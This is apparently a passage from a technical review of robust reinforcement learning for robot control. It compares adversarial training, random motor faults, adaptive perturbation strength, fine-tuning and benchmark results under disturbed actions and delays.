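In the experiments, an adversary could raise or lower the agent's commands, which ranged from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25. The software clipped the agent's and adversary's actions separately but not their sum, because clipping the sum would have let the agent cancel some pushes by always requesting full torque. Vinitsky and colleagues then tested the agents against adversaries from other training runs, with 20 episodes per pairing. Agents trained against one adversary earned high returns against it but far lower returns against adversaries from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries did well against both familiar and unfamiliar ones. The return at the end of adversarial training can therefore greatly overstate an agent's robustness.

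A population might look good in this test simply because its adversaries are weak. The total amount of experience was fixed, so each of three adversaries got only about a third of it. Vinitsky and colleagues answer this objection with tests on robots with altered friction, where no adversary was present:

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
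| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

On Hopper, three adversaries gave a much better result than one, so weak opponents can't be the whole explanation there. On Ant, the difference was only 2 percent. In Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole tests, agents trained with RAP had no consistent advantage over those trained without an adversary.

It isn't obvious why a population should help at all. If $R(\theta, \phi)$ is the return of agent $\theta$ against adversary $\phi$, then for any fixed agent

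$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(\theta, \phi_i) = \min_{\phi} R(\theta, \phi),$$

because every adversary does best by using the worst attack. A population of perfectly trained adversaries would put no more pressure on a fixed agent than a single one. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, prove a similar result for an agent that faces the worst member of a group, and conclude that the benefit lies in the optimisation. Real adversaries often get stuck on mediocre attacks, and several attempts are more likely to include a good one. A population can also keep a push to the left and a push to the right in play at the same time, which one deterministic network can't do in the same state.

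Dong and colleagues then train the agent on its average return against the worst few adversaries, to make it less pessimistic. By the same argument, this average would equal the worst case if all the adversaries were perfect, so the objective is milder only if some of them are imperfect. GRAD, the population method for slowly changing errors, has clearer results against newly trained action adversaries.

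Another option is to train the agent normally and make it more robust once it is in use. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) take this approach in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and describe instability and loss of performance as typical of adversarial training. Their agent plans ahead at each step, using a learned model to predict the next states. The planner shifts each prediction, within a set radius, towards the state with the lowest estimated value. This made the agent more robust to changed physical parameters in Hopper and on a simulated robot arm, but required extra computation for every action. They did not test the method with disturbed actions.

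## Choosing the strength and source of training perturbations

Perturbations that are too weak teach an agent little, and ones that are too strong make it overcautious. In the cliff example, suppose the walker trains with alpha at 0.1 and learns to take the detour, which is worth 6, but the adversary actually takes control on only 0.5 percent of steps. The short path would then be worth about 8.4, so the walker loses 2.4 points by being too cautious. If it trains with alpha at 0.005 and the true value is 0.1, it takes the short path and averages −19.8, which is 25.8 points worse than the detour. Overestimating the threat does less harm here, but a very strong disturbance can prevent learning altogether, as Pan and colleagues found when their racing agent faced its adversary from the start.

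*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, by Liu, Kuang and Wang, looked for this trade-off in simulated robots by training SAC agents against a blending adversary, as in the NR-MDP. With alpha at 0.01, the agents did about as well on undisturbed robots as agents trained without an adversary. With alpha at 0.2, the undisturbed return dropped markedly on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but on most robots the agents kept a larger share of their return when the robot's mass changed. An agent that keeps a larger share can still end with a lower return. For example, one that falls from 2,000 to 1,400 keeps 70 percent but ends below one that falls from 3,000 to 1,500. Between the two settings, the undisturbed return generally fell as alpha rose, but not steadily, so finding a good value can take many training runs.

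### Random errors in motor strength

The simplest perturbations are random. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) uses them to fix a known weakness of optimal controllers. It studies the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, in which a controller uses noisy, partial readings of a linear system to minimise a quadratic penalty on the state and the command.

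A controller's gain margin is the range of factors that can multiply the motor's strength without making the system unstable. For the cart with accurate readings and $k = 1$, the range is 0 to 2. John Doyle showed in 1978 that an optimal LQG controller can have almost no margin. In Venkataraman and Seiler's version of his example, the range is 0.9802 to 1.0007, so a motor 0.1 percent stronger than expected makes the system unstable.

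Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it optimises the same objective. Venkataraman and Seiler searched for a controller by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The best one had an expected cost 8 percent above the optimum and tolerated motor strengths between 0.963 and 1.011. More data wouldn't have helped, because they calculated each controller's expected cost exactly instead of estimating it from simulations.

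In this example, adding stronger random pushes during training shrinks the margin further. The pushes are the same size whatever the controller does, and the best response to larger ones is to react more strongly to each reading. Strong reactions are risky when there is an error in motor strength, because the effect of that error grows with the command. Venkataraman and Seiler therefore multiply the command by $1 + \delta$ during training, drawing $\delta$ at random between $-b$ and $b$ each time they collect data. They tested values of $b$ from 0 to 0.4, with 20 searches for each. Larger values widened the margin but worsened performance, both in this example and in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft.

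They leave the theory to future work, but a short argument suggests why $b$ controls the margin. If $\delta$ stays fixed during each run, a controller that is unstable for part of the range from $-b$ to $b$ has infinite cost there, so its average cost is also infinite. Any controller with a finite average cost must therefore be stable for almost every motor strength between $1-b$ and $1+b$. In practice, a search that samples only some values of $\delta$ gives a weaker guarantee.

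### Shifts computed at every step

With several motors, random errors seldom combine in the most harmful way. Tan and colleagues instead compute a shift at every training step of their lunar lander, using projected gradient descent:

1. Draw an action from the policy.
2. Move it repeatedly in the direction that lowers its probability under the policy, until it stops changing.
3. Reduce the total shift to fit the budget.
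4. Execute the shifted action, and update the policy with PPO as usual.

The agents' rewards stabilised after about 4,500 episodes with the $\ell_1$ budget and 9,000 with the $\ell_2$ budget.

The attack has no access to the reward function, so it uses an action's low probability under the policy as a rough sign that the action is bad. The policy is Gaussian, so its probability falls equally on both sides of the mean, and the search pushes the sampled action further from the mean on whichever side it already lies. The direction of the push is therefore largely random, and some pushes may help the agent. The attack is probably weaker than the worst case in the training objective, which may be one reason the agents learned to cope with it so well.

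### Adversaries with a goal of their own

The same group also tried an adversary that learns its perturbations by reinforcement learning. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020), the adversary alters the commands of a simulated robot that drives to a target, and is trained to steer the robot to a different place. It can observe the robot's commands but has no access to the policy network.

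Of three ways to train the agent against this adversary, only fine-tuning an already competent agent worked. Training both from scratch failed, as did training a new agent against an already trained adversary. Before fine-tuning, the attacked agent reached its own goal about once per episode and the adversary's goal 10.8 times. Afterwards, it reached its own goal 5.7 times and the adversary's 6.0 times. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of goals it reached without an attack by 18 percent, from 11.5 to 9.4.

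Of the five fine-tuned agents in these averages, three also resisted newly trained adversaries, but two remained vulnerable. Lee and colleagues suspect that the perturbations were too strong for those two to learn anything useful, and suggest increasing the strength gradually.

They also found that some ordinary policies resist the attack without special training. Among 20 policies for a car-like robot, those that more often commanded full power in either direction were harder to steer off course. A likely reason is that extreme commands leave a safety margin. If the attacker can shift a command by 0.5, a command of 1 still delivers at least 0.5 in the intended direction, whereas a command of 0.3 can become −0.2. The three agents that benefited from fine-tuning also used extreme commands more often afterwards.

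The drawback is jerky, on-off control, which wears out mechanical parts. This kind of control also conflicts with the usual defence against disturbed observations, which is to make the policy smooth. The benefit probably doesn't extend to scaling errors, since a weak motor loses the most torque when the command is largest.

### Adjusting the strength during training

Liu, Kuang and Wang try to avoid choosing a fixed strength. Their method, A2P, replaces the NR-MDP's fixed alpha with a weight $\epsilon$ that starts at 0.1 and changes during training. Let $d_i$ be the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's at update $i$, and $\bar d_i$ its moving average. The updates are

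$$\bar d_i = \beta\,\bar d_{i-1} + (1-\beta)\,d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \epsilon_{i-1} + c\,\operatorname{sgn}(\bar d_{i-1} - d_i)\;\sigma\big(|\bar d_{i-1} - d_i|\big),$$

where $c$ sets the step size and $\sigma$ is presumably the logistic function.

In these equations, the adversary's weight rises when its action is closer to the agent's than it has recently been. The paper's text describes the opposite, a weaker attack when the two actions are close. The equations make more sense, because the executed action differs from the agent's by $\epsilon d$, and raising $\epsilon$ when $d$ falls keeps this difference steadier. Neither version uses the reward, so the attack can get stronger while the agent is failing.

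On four simulated robots, A2P's return without disturbances stayed close to SAC's in most tasks, while using a fixed weight lowered the return. A2P also did better than both when mass and friction changed together, in 121 combinations per robot. It performed well in more of the changed conditions than a version that drew $\epsilon$ at random in each training epoch. The paper shows these results only as heatmaps, so the size of the advantage is unclear. None of these tests disturbed the actions.

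Another of the paper's results raises doubts about how much the adaptation contributes. With $\beta = 1$, the moving average stays at its starting value of zero, so the equations reduce $\epsilon$ at every update until the adversary has no influence. On Hopper, agents trained with this setting earned 2,972 without an attack and 2,566 when an attacker disturbed the observations. Those trained with the best setting, $\beta = 0.5$, earned 3,043 and 2,621, but the differences are far smaller than the spread of the results. If the software follows the equations, agents trained with an adversary that soon loses its influence did about as well on Hopper as those trained with one that adapts throughout training.

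### Fine-tuning a policy that already works

Policies trained only on recorded data are fragile when motors fail, and simply altering the recorded actions made them worse. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* continues their training in a simulator with faulty motors. The method has three stages:

1. Train a policy for 5 million steps on recordings of an expert with working motors, using TD3+BC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions.
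2. Use differential evolution to find scaling faults that do the most damage to this policy.
3. Train it for another million steps in the simulator without the penalty, and apply one of these faults with probability $q$.

The learner stores its intended actions, so it can discover which commands compensate for a fault. The scaling factors stay within the limits that Ayabe and colleagues used for the same robots. For the results in the table, $q$ was 0.5 on Hopper and 0.1 on the other two robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

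| Robot | Motors in the test | Recorded data only | From scratch, adversarial faults | Fine-tuned, no faults | Fine-tuned, random faults | Fine-tuned, adversarial faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Working | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper | Random faults | 62.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Hopper | Adversarial faults | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Working | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
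| HalfCheetah | Random faults | 75.0 | 30.5 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial faults | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | Working | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant | Random faults | 86.6 | 31.8 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Ant | Adversarial faults | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Fine-tuning on adversarial faults gave by far the best protection against such faults on Hopper and Ant. On HalfCheetah, fine-tuning on random faults worked almost as well. Fine-tuning on random faults also scored higher than fine-tuning on adversarial faults in every test with working motors or random faults, so it may be the better choice for a designer who expects ordinary wear and not an attacker. Agents trained from scratch did much worse than the fine-tuned ones, but they also lacked the expert recordings and the 5 million steps of earlier training.

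The scores under adversarial faults are probably too high. The researchers generated new faults for the tests, but again chose them to harm the original policy rather than the fine-tuned one. In a longer run, the fine-tuned Ant scored 118.5 with adversarial faults and 110.1 with random ones. The worst faults for that policy would do at least as much damage as random faults within the same limits.

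The longer runs, of 3 million steps, also varied $q$, which controls how often faults occur and not how large they are. One schedule raised it at a constant rate. An adaptive schedule changed it according to the agent's smoothed test score $\bar R_n$:

$$q_{n+1} = q_n + \eta\,(\bar R_n - \bar R_{n-1}).$$

Because the changes add up, $q$ depends only on how far the smoothed score has risen since the start, unless $q$ reaches 0 or 1. The score comes from tests at the current fault rate, so if more frequent faults lower the score, $q$ falls again.

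The researchers gave both schedules the same average exposure to faults. After 3 million steps, the two schedules' scores under adversarial faults differed by less than 3 points on each robot. With working motors, the adaptive schedule was ahead by 21 points on Hopper, 4 on HalfCheetah and 7 on Ant. The Hopper result is unreliable because the adaptive agent scored 100, 75 and 98 at successive checkpoints, and was behind the constant-rate schedule at the second. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) similarly raises the permitted size of observation attacks gradually during training.

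The strength trade-off appeared again in a separate test of the constant-rate schedule, where raising the final value of $q$ improved the scores under adversarial faults on all three robots but lowered them with working motors. When the fine-tuning study repeated the method with a different pair of learning algorithms, robustness again improved greatly, but Hopper's score with working motors fell from 108 to 74.

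The most informative comparison concerns how the faults change over time. Instead of holding the scaling factors fixed through an episode, the researchers recomputed them at every step, using five gradient steps that lowered the critic's estimate of the return. The size limits stayed the same. These are the scores after 3 million steps, with the adaptive schedule for the fixed faults:

| Robot | Faults in fine-tuning | Working motors | Fixed faults | Faults recomputed at every step |
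|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | No fine-tuning | 111.1 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| Hopper | Fixed | 97.5 | 81.5 | 73.0 |
| Hopper | Recomputed | 79.2 | 69.6 | 85.1 |
| HalfCheetah | No fine-tuning | 96.6 | 12.1 | 35.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Fixed | 93.0 | 75.1 | 51.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Recomputed | 70.1 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| Ant | No fine-tuning | 119.9 | −21.0 | 72.1 |
| Ant | Fixed | 130.8 | 118.5 | 49.6 |
| Ant | Recomputed | 130.4 | 103.1 | 97.1 |

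Each kind of training protected best against its own kind of fault. On Ant, fine-tuning on fixed faults lowered the score under changing faults from 72 to 50, so training against a permanently weak motor can make a robot more vulnerable to one whose strength fluctuates. The method does not cover delay or saturation. It also has no explicit way to set the balance between robustness and normal performance, and that balance may still depend on the task.

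### Training without disturbed actions

In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) perturb the weights of the policy network during training rather than the actions. They look for a "flat" maximum, where small changes to the weights hardly reduce the return. To find one, they combine PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique from supervised learning. Each update computes the gradient and moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the return fastest, then computes a second gradient there and applies it to the original weights.

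In a navigation task with a narrow gap between two obstacles, ordinary PPO takes the short route through the gap. The flat version goes around because a small change to the weights bends the path slightly, which causes a collision in the gap but is harmless in open space. A small error in the actions bends the path in much the same way.

The formal link starts from the same idea. If the weights $\theta$ change by a small amount $e$, the policy's average action in state $s$ shifts by about $J(s)\,e$, where $J(s)$ is the matrix of derivatives of that action with respect to the weights. If the return stays the same for every weight change up to size $E$, it also stays the same for the action shifts that those changes produce. Lee and Yoon conclude that the policy tolerates action shifts up to a size $\Delta$, with

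$$\Delta \le \lVert J \rVert\, E + O(E^2).$$

This is an upper limit on the tolerance, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy can withstand a shift of any particular size. The argument works well for a constant motor bias, because changing one weight in a linear output layer can add the same amount to every command. It doesn't cover errors that jump at random from one step to the next, since a small change to the weights can't produce them.

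The experiments nevertheless used this kind of error. They trained the flat policies without disturbances, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every action. The table gives returns without and with noise. RNAC is another robust algorithm, designed for uncertain transitions.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,758 → 1,469 | 3,217 → 1,467 | 4,883 → 607 |
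| RNAC | 5,484 → 2,014 | 3,445 → 1,321 | 4,147 → 652 |
| RARL | 4,996 → 3,412 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 4,020 → 764 |
| Flat PPO | 6,523 → 4,949 | 3,766 → 2,312 | 5,129 → 2,033 |

Flat PPO had the highest return in every column, with and without noise. Part of its advantage under noise comes from its higher return without noise. Noise reduced RARL's return by about as much as Flat PPO's on HalfCheetah and by less on Hopper. Lee and Yoon did not test the policies against an adversary that chooses the action errors, so the results support the method for random faults but not for attacks.

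The method also reduced the damage from action noise when applied to TRPO, an older algorithm. The paper's figures for plain TRPO under changed mass and friction are identical to those for PPO in every case. This suggests a copying error, so that part of the comparison adds no evidence.

The method takes less time than training an adversary. On Hopper, it reached a return of 3,000 in 590 seconds, compared with 547 for PPO and 2,411 for RARL. It still requires choosing a strength, $\rho$, which sets how far the weights move. A radius of 0.01 worked best on Hopper, while 0.001 and 0.005 gave little improvement over PPO, and 0.05 and 0.1 made training unstable.

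## How trained policies perform on shared benchmarks

Most of the results so far are hard to compare because each method's designers chose their own tests. Shared benchmarks test many algorithms under the same disturbances, but a score still means little without a full description of the disturbance, because "action noise of 0.1" can mean several things.

### What a fair test specifies

Chen and colleagues define each disturbance in their library, RobustRLlib, by where it enters, which quantity it alters, how the software constructs it, its size, how often it changes, its schedule over the episode, and the random seed.

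Action errors with the same stated level can differ in strength. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated robot hands that play the piano, with action errors at levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The level is the standard deviation for Gaussian noise, the largest possible error for uniform noise, and the error itself for a constant shift. At a level of 0.10, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.10 for Gaussian noise and the shift, but only 0.058 for uniform noise. The shift also pushes the same way at every step, while random errors partly cancel.

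Benchmarks differ in whether all motors receive the same error. Robust Gymnasium's documented code draws one random number and adds it to every motor's command, so all the joints err by the same amount in the same direction. RobustRLlib draws a separate error for each motor. Two policies that both withstand "Gaussian noise of 0.1" may therefore have passed different tests.

The effect of an error also depends on whether it enters before or after the software clips the command. Suppose a network outputs 1.5 for a motor with a limit of 1. An error of −0.2 before clipping gives 1.3, which the software cuts to 1, so the error has no effect. If the same error enters after clipping, the motor receives 0.8 instead of 1.

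A fair test also specifies whether the disturbance adapts to the policy and includes the undisturbed score. The choice of metric can change the conclusion. In one piano-playing test, noisy observations hardly affected the reward but cut the F1 score, which measures whether the hands press the right keys, from about 0.29 to 0.15.

### The action disturbances on offer

Robust Gymnasium's built-in action disturbances are the first three in this table, and RobustRLlib has all seven.

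| Disturbance | Size of the error | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | No hard limit, but large errors are rare | Can jump at every draw |
| Uniform noise | Limited | Can jump at every draw |
| Constant shift | Limited | None |
| Opposition to the command | Limited | Follows the command |
| Opposition to the part of the command that leads to the goal | Limited | Follows the command |
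| Rotation of a two-dimensional command | Proportional to the command | Follows the command |
| Changed motor strength | Proportional to the command | Fixed factor, slow ramp or slow cycle |

The first two are smooth only in size, if we ignore the rare large Gaussian errors. A constant shift is smooth in both size and time, but if the software applies it only at every hundredth step, it switches on and off abruptly and is smooth only in size.

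Rotation changes a command's direction but not its magnitude. Rotating by an angle $\theta$ shifts the command by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times its magnitude, which is 1.15 times at 70 degrees and 1.41 times at 90 degrees. An agent trained with a fixed rotation could learn to correct this large error by rotating its commands by the same angle in the opposite direction, but RobustRLlib applies rotation to policies trained without it.

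The tests that vary motor strength come closest to slow drift. On the one-legged Hopper, one test lowers motor strength steadily from 100 to 80 percent over 1,000 steps (8 seconds). Another cycles it between 80 and 120 percent, taking 2 seconds in each direction.

None of the seven can replace the command with an arbitrary one, so these tests don't cover abrupt distortion. However, Gu and colleagues let users supply their own adversary, and demonstrate this with a language model that falsifies a robot's observations. The earlier results on the Ant robot also showed that opposing the command is not the worst case.

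Gu and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on the HalfCheetah robot with Gaussian action noise of 0.1 and 0.15. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the agents had trained without it. They tested robust algorithms in changed environments instead of with disturbed actions.

### How robust methods ranked in RobustRLlib

Chen and colleagues used 273 perturbation configurations. They tested 20 algorithms on 220 of them in the main comparison. Another 44 isolate individual sources of disturbance, and the remaining 9 include combinations. They generally trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the final policies and ran each for 20 episodes per condition. They scaled the returns so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference returns for each task, such as those of a random policy and an expert.

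The library lists changes in motor strength as changes in dynamics, but they also fit the definition of an action perturbation. By that definition, 76 of the 220 main configurations disturb actions by changing the strength of motors or engines, and another 8 do so by opposing or rotating the command in a maze. The other 136 change gravity, body shape, friction or wind. The motor tests are fairly gentle because they scale all of a robot's motors by the same factor, whereas Ayabe and colleagues searched for the worst factor for each joint.

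The robust algorithms led the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest of four disturbance levels and 5.1 points at the most severe. For the walking robots, these levels are changes of 10 and 40 percent. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew, so the smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that robust training became less useful in relative terms. If both groups' scores halved, the gap would halve too.

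Part of the lead also comes from stronger base algorithms. Offline methods that train with a generative model of the environment beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points, but their own base algorithm by only 2.5 (95 percent interval: −0.3 to 4.9). The two groups of online methods had clearer gains of 5.5 and 6.6 points over their own base algorithms.

Five of the tests on Hopper disturb the command directly, with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, a constant shift of 0.05, and opposition of 0.10 after clipping or 0.20 before it. The best online method in these tests was ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that disturbs observations, has a penalty on sensitivity to observations, and has a memory of the last 100 steps. The memory may explain part of the result, since memory let the controller in the cart example remove a constant motor error. Longer training may also explain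 it, since ATLA-SA-PPO trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO and 1 million for SAC.

This ranking doesn't cover training on the PR-MDP or the NR-MDP, because the library lists no robust method that targets action disturbances. Of the 15 entries, nine target changed dynamics, four target observations and two target changes in the meaning of a scene. Two methods train on similar disturbances in particular tasks. For the walking robots, domain randomisation draws a new motor strength between 90 and 110 percent for each training episode. In a reaching task, RARL's adversary perturbs the commanded hand movement with a magnitude of 0.1.

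The piano benchmark includes a method designed for action disturbances, A2P, a variant of SAC that adjusts its adversary's strength during training. Xu and colleagues found that A2P and plain SAC both outperformed the other three algorithms on a two-handed piece with Gaussian action noise. Since plain SAC has no adversary, A2P's good result may come more from its base algorithm than from its adversarial training.

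Xu and colleagues also compared six kinds of disturbance on PPO. Disturbed actions and shifted starting positions of the hands did the most harm, while changes in gravity and friction generally did less. This ranking depends on the range chosen for each disturbance. Their largest change in gravity was about 15 percent, and there is no basis for equating that with an action error of 0.15. When Chen and colleagues combined disturbances on Hopper, using ranges from a real humanoid system, changed dynamics did the most harm, followed by delay.

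### Action delay

A delay is neither a replacement by an arbitrary action nor a bounded shift. If the delay lasts $d$ steps, the executed action is

$$a'_t = a_{t-d}.$$

With a delay of $d$ steps, the executed action is always one that the policy chose earlier, but the error can be large. If the policy switches from 1 to −1, a one-step delay causes an error of 2. If the policy never changes its command by more than $c$ per step, the error is at most $dc$. Changing commands slowly therefore gives a policy some protection against delay, but not against an added shift.

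Delay also changes how strongly a controller should react. With a one-step delay and no other errors, the cart that corrects a fraction $k$ of its distance from the mark follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}.$$

Without a delay, the cart settles for any $k$ between 0 and 2. A one-step delay lowers the upper limit to 1, and a two-step delay lowers it to about 0.62. Under a one-step delay, $k = 1$, which was best against random motor errors, makes the cart swing back and forth forever.

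Walking robots are similarly sensitive to delay. In the combined Hopper test, a delay of one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) reduced the score by about two-thirds. Chen and colleagues explain that a late correction makes a balancing robot fall instead of just slowing it down.

Another test subjected a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, or one to four control steps. The two policies with the highest returns across five severe conditions survived the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the delayed episodes. SPiDR-PPO, a method that penalises behaviour when its models make different predictions about what will happen next, had the highest survival rate and return under delay.

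The G1 results don't show how much of this advantage comes from the penalty, because SPiDR-PPO's training included delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds while ordinary PPO trained on the undisturbed task. A comparison with DR-PPO, which uses randomisation without the penalty, would be more informative if DR-PPO had trained with the same delays as SPiDR-PPO. The paper's general description implies that it did, but the separate list of DR-PPO's settings for the G1 includes only noisy observations and pushes.

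### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a plain-language instruction, and outputs robot commands. Developers usually train these models on recorded demonstrations and sometimes improve them with reinforcement learning. In *RobustVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the models' actions in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The table shows success rates (%) for some of the models at different standard deviations of the noise.

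| Model | Final training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Demonstrations | 53.6 | 39.2 | 11.7 |
| π0 | Demonstrations | 77.5 | 42.5 | 18.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Demonstrations | 87.4 | 52.3 | 20.7 |
| RIPT-VLA | Reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 48.1 | 18.8 |
| RobustVLA | Reinforcement learning with robustness penalties | 88.5 | 53.1 | 22.7 |

Tripling the noise reduced RobustVLA's success rate by 66 percentage points, far more than the differences between the best models. RobustVLA beat RIPT-VLA by 4 to 5 points, but it beat OpenVLA-OFT, which was trained only on demonstrations, by 2 points at most. Each figure covers 40 tasks with 50 trials per task, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

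RobustVLA adds two penalties to PPO. One limits the policy's sensitivity to observations, and the other limits how far its average action moves from one version of the policy to the next. Zhang and colleagues justify the second penalty with a bound on the loss of return compared with an expert:

$$\text{loss} \le O\big(H L_r L_f^H\big)\Big(\epsilon + \sum_i \delta_i + \sigma\sqrt{n}\Big).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $L_r$ and $L_f$ limit how strongly the reward and the next state respond to small changes. The initial policy is a distance $\epsilon$ from the expert, and update $i$ changes the policy by $\delta_i$. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and actions have $n$ dimensions.

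The penalty reduces the $\delta_i$ terms but not the noise term. A policy that never learned anything would minimize the sum of $\delta_i$, so the bound supports cautious updates but doesn't explain how a policy could tolerate motor errors. The bound is also very loose when errors grow over time. If $L_f$ is 1.1 and the task takes 100 steps, the factor $L_f^H$ alone is about 13,800. Experiments give the penalties some support, since removing either one lowered the success rate when the camera image was rotated and the actions had noise of 0.1.

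For these models, too, which disturbance does the most harm depends on how strong the disturbances are. RobustVLA succeeded 42 percent of the time with shifted images, 97 percent with partly erased images, and from 89 down to 23 percent with action noise. Chen and colleagues tested a different model, π0.5, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest levels, the model kept 95 percent of its undisturbed performance under changed gravity but only 33 percent with blurred images.

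### Recovering from a burst of wrong actions

*LeCompass* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces many actions in a row. The controller, a planner not trained by reinforcement learning, uses a learned model to predict the results of possible action sequences. In one task, it pushes a T-shaped block into position. Once the planner has run for 40 percent of the duration of a recorded demonstration, random commands from the full allowed range replace its actions for at least 15 steps. The planner then gets the same number of extra steps.

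The table gives success rates, in percent over 500 episodes, for three ways of choosing the planner's targets. The first always uses the final goal. The second uses waypoints from the demonstration on a fixed schedule. In the third, a new intermediate target is chosen based on the planner's current observation.

| Actions replaced | Final goal only | Timed waypoints | Targets from observation |
|---|---|---|---|
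| 0 | 5.2 | 59.2 | 58.1 |
| 15 | 4.2 | 20.2 | 29.0 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| 45 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 12.2 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Choosing targets from observation worked better than following a timetable after the shorter bursts of random actions, but the advantage had disappeared after a burst of 90. A timetable keeps advancing while the random actions undo the planner's progress, so its next waypoint may no longer make sense. The undisturbed score also matters when comparing planners. The planner in the first column kept 81 percent of its success rate after a burst of 15, but only because that rate was already very low.

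In a navigation task, a burst of 15 random moves had less effect, lowering the success rate from 40.6 to 32.6 percent with timed waypoints and from 31.2 to 28.4 percent with targets from observation. This may be because a random move in an empty room only wastes time, while one beside a block can knock the block out of position.

A much shorter fault can do more damage if it comes at a critical moment. In a third task, a robot arm carries a cube, and the disturbance forces the gripper open for up to three steps once the arm has a stable hold. Without a recovery routine, the arm completed 5.8 percent of 1,000 episodes, compared with 86.0 percent without the disturbance. With a routine that detects the loss of contact and tries once more to pick up the cube, it completed 80.4 percent. Shi and colleagues designed the routine for this kind of failure and tested it on only one type of forced opening.

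### Real hardware and matched comparisons

All of these results come from simulators. Chen and colleagues' battery test is the closest to hardware, because logs from the real robot helped set its disturbance levels. The logged execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians correspond to the second of the four simulated levels. This makes the test more realistic, but a real motor can also overheat, stick or reach its limit while its response is delayed. Testing each disturbance separately would miss such combinations.

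These benchmarks also don't compare abrupt and smooth distortion at equal strength, even when the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP use the same alpha. Suppose the agent chooses 0 and the adversary always chooses 1 or −1. With alpha at 0.1, replacement in the PR-MDP causes an error of 1 on a tenth of the steps, while blending in the NR-MDP causes an error of 0.1 on every step. The average absolute error is 0.1 in both cases, but the root-mean-square error is 0.32 under replacement and 0.1 under blending. To match the root-mean-square errors, the replacement probability would have to be 0.01.

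The fairer match depends on the task, so a good comparison would report both. It would also keep the duration of the errors the same and train a new adversary of each kind against every frozen policy.

RobustRLlib's motor tests on Hopper are nearly a matched comparison of constant and drifting errors, since the fixed, ramped and cycled strengths all stay within 20 percent of normal. However, the fixed motor is 20 percent too weak throughout, while the ramped one averages only 10 percent too weak over a full episode. A robot that falls early in the ramp never reaches the weakest setting.
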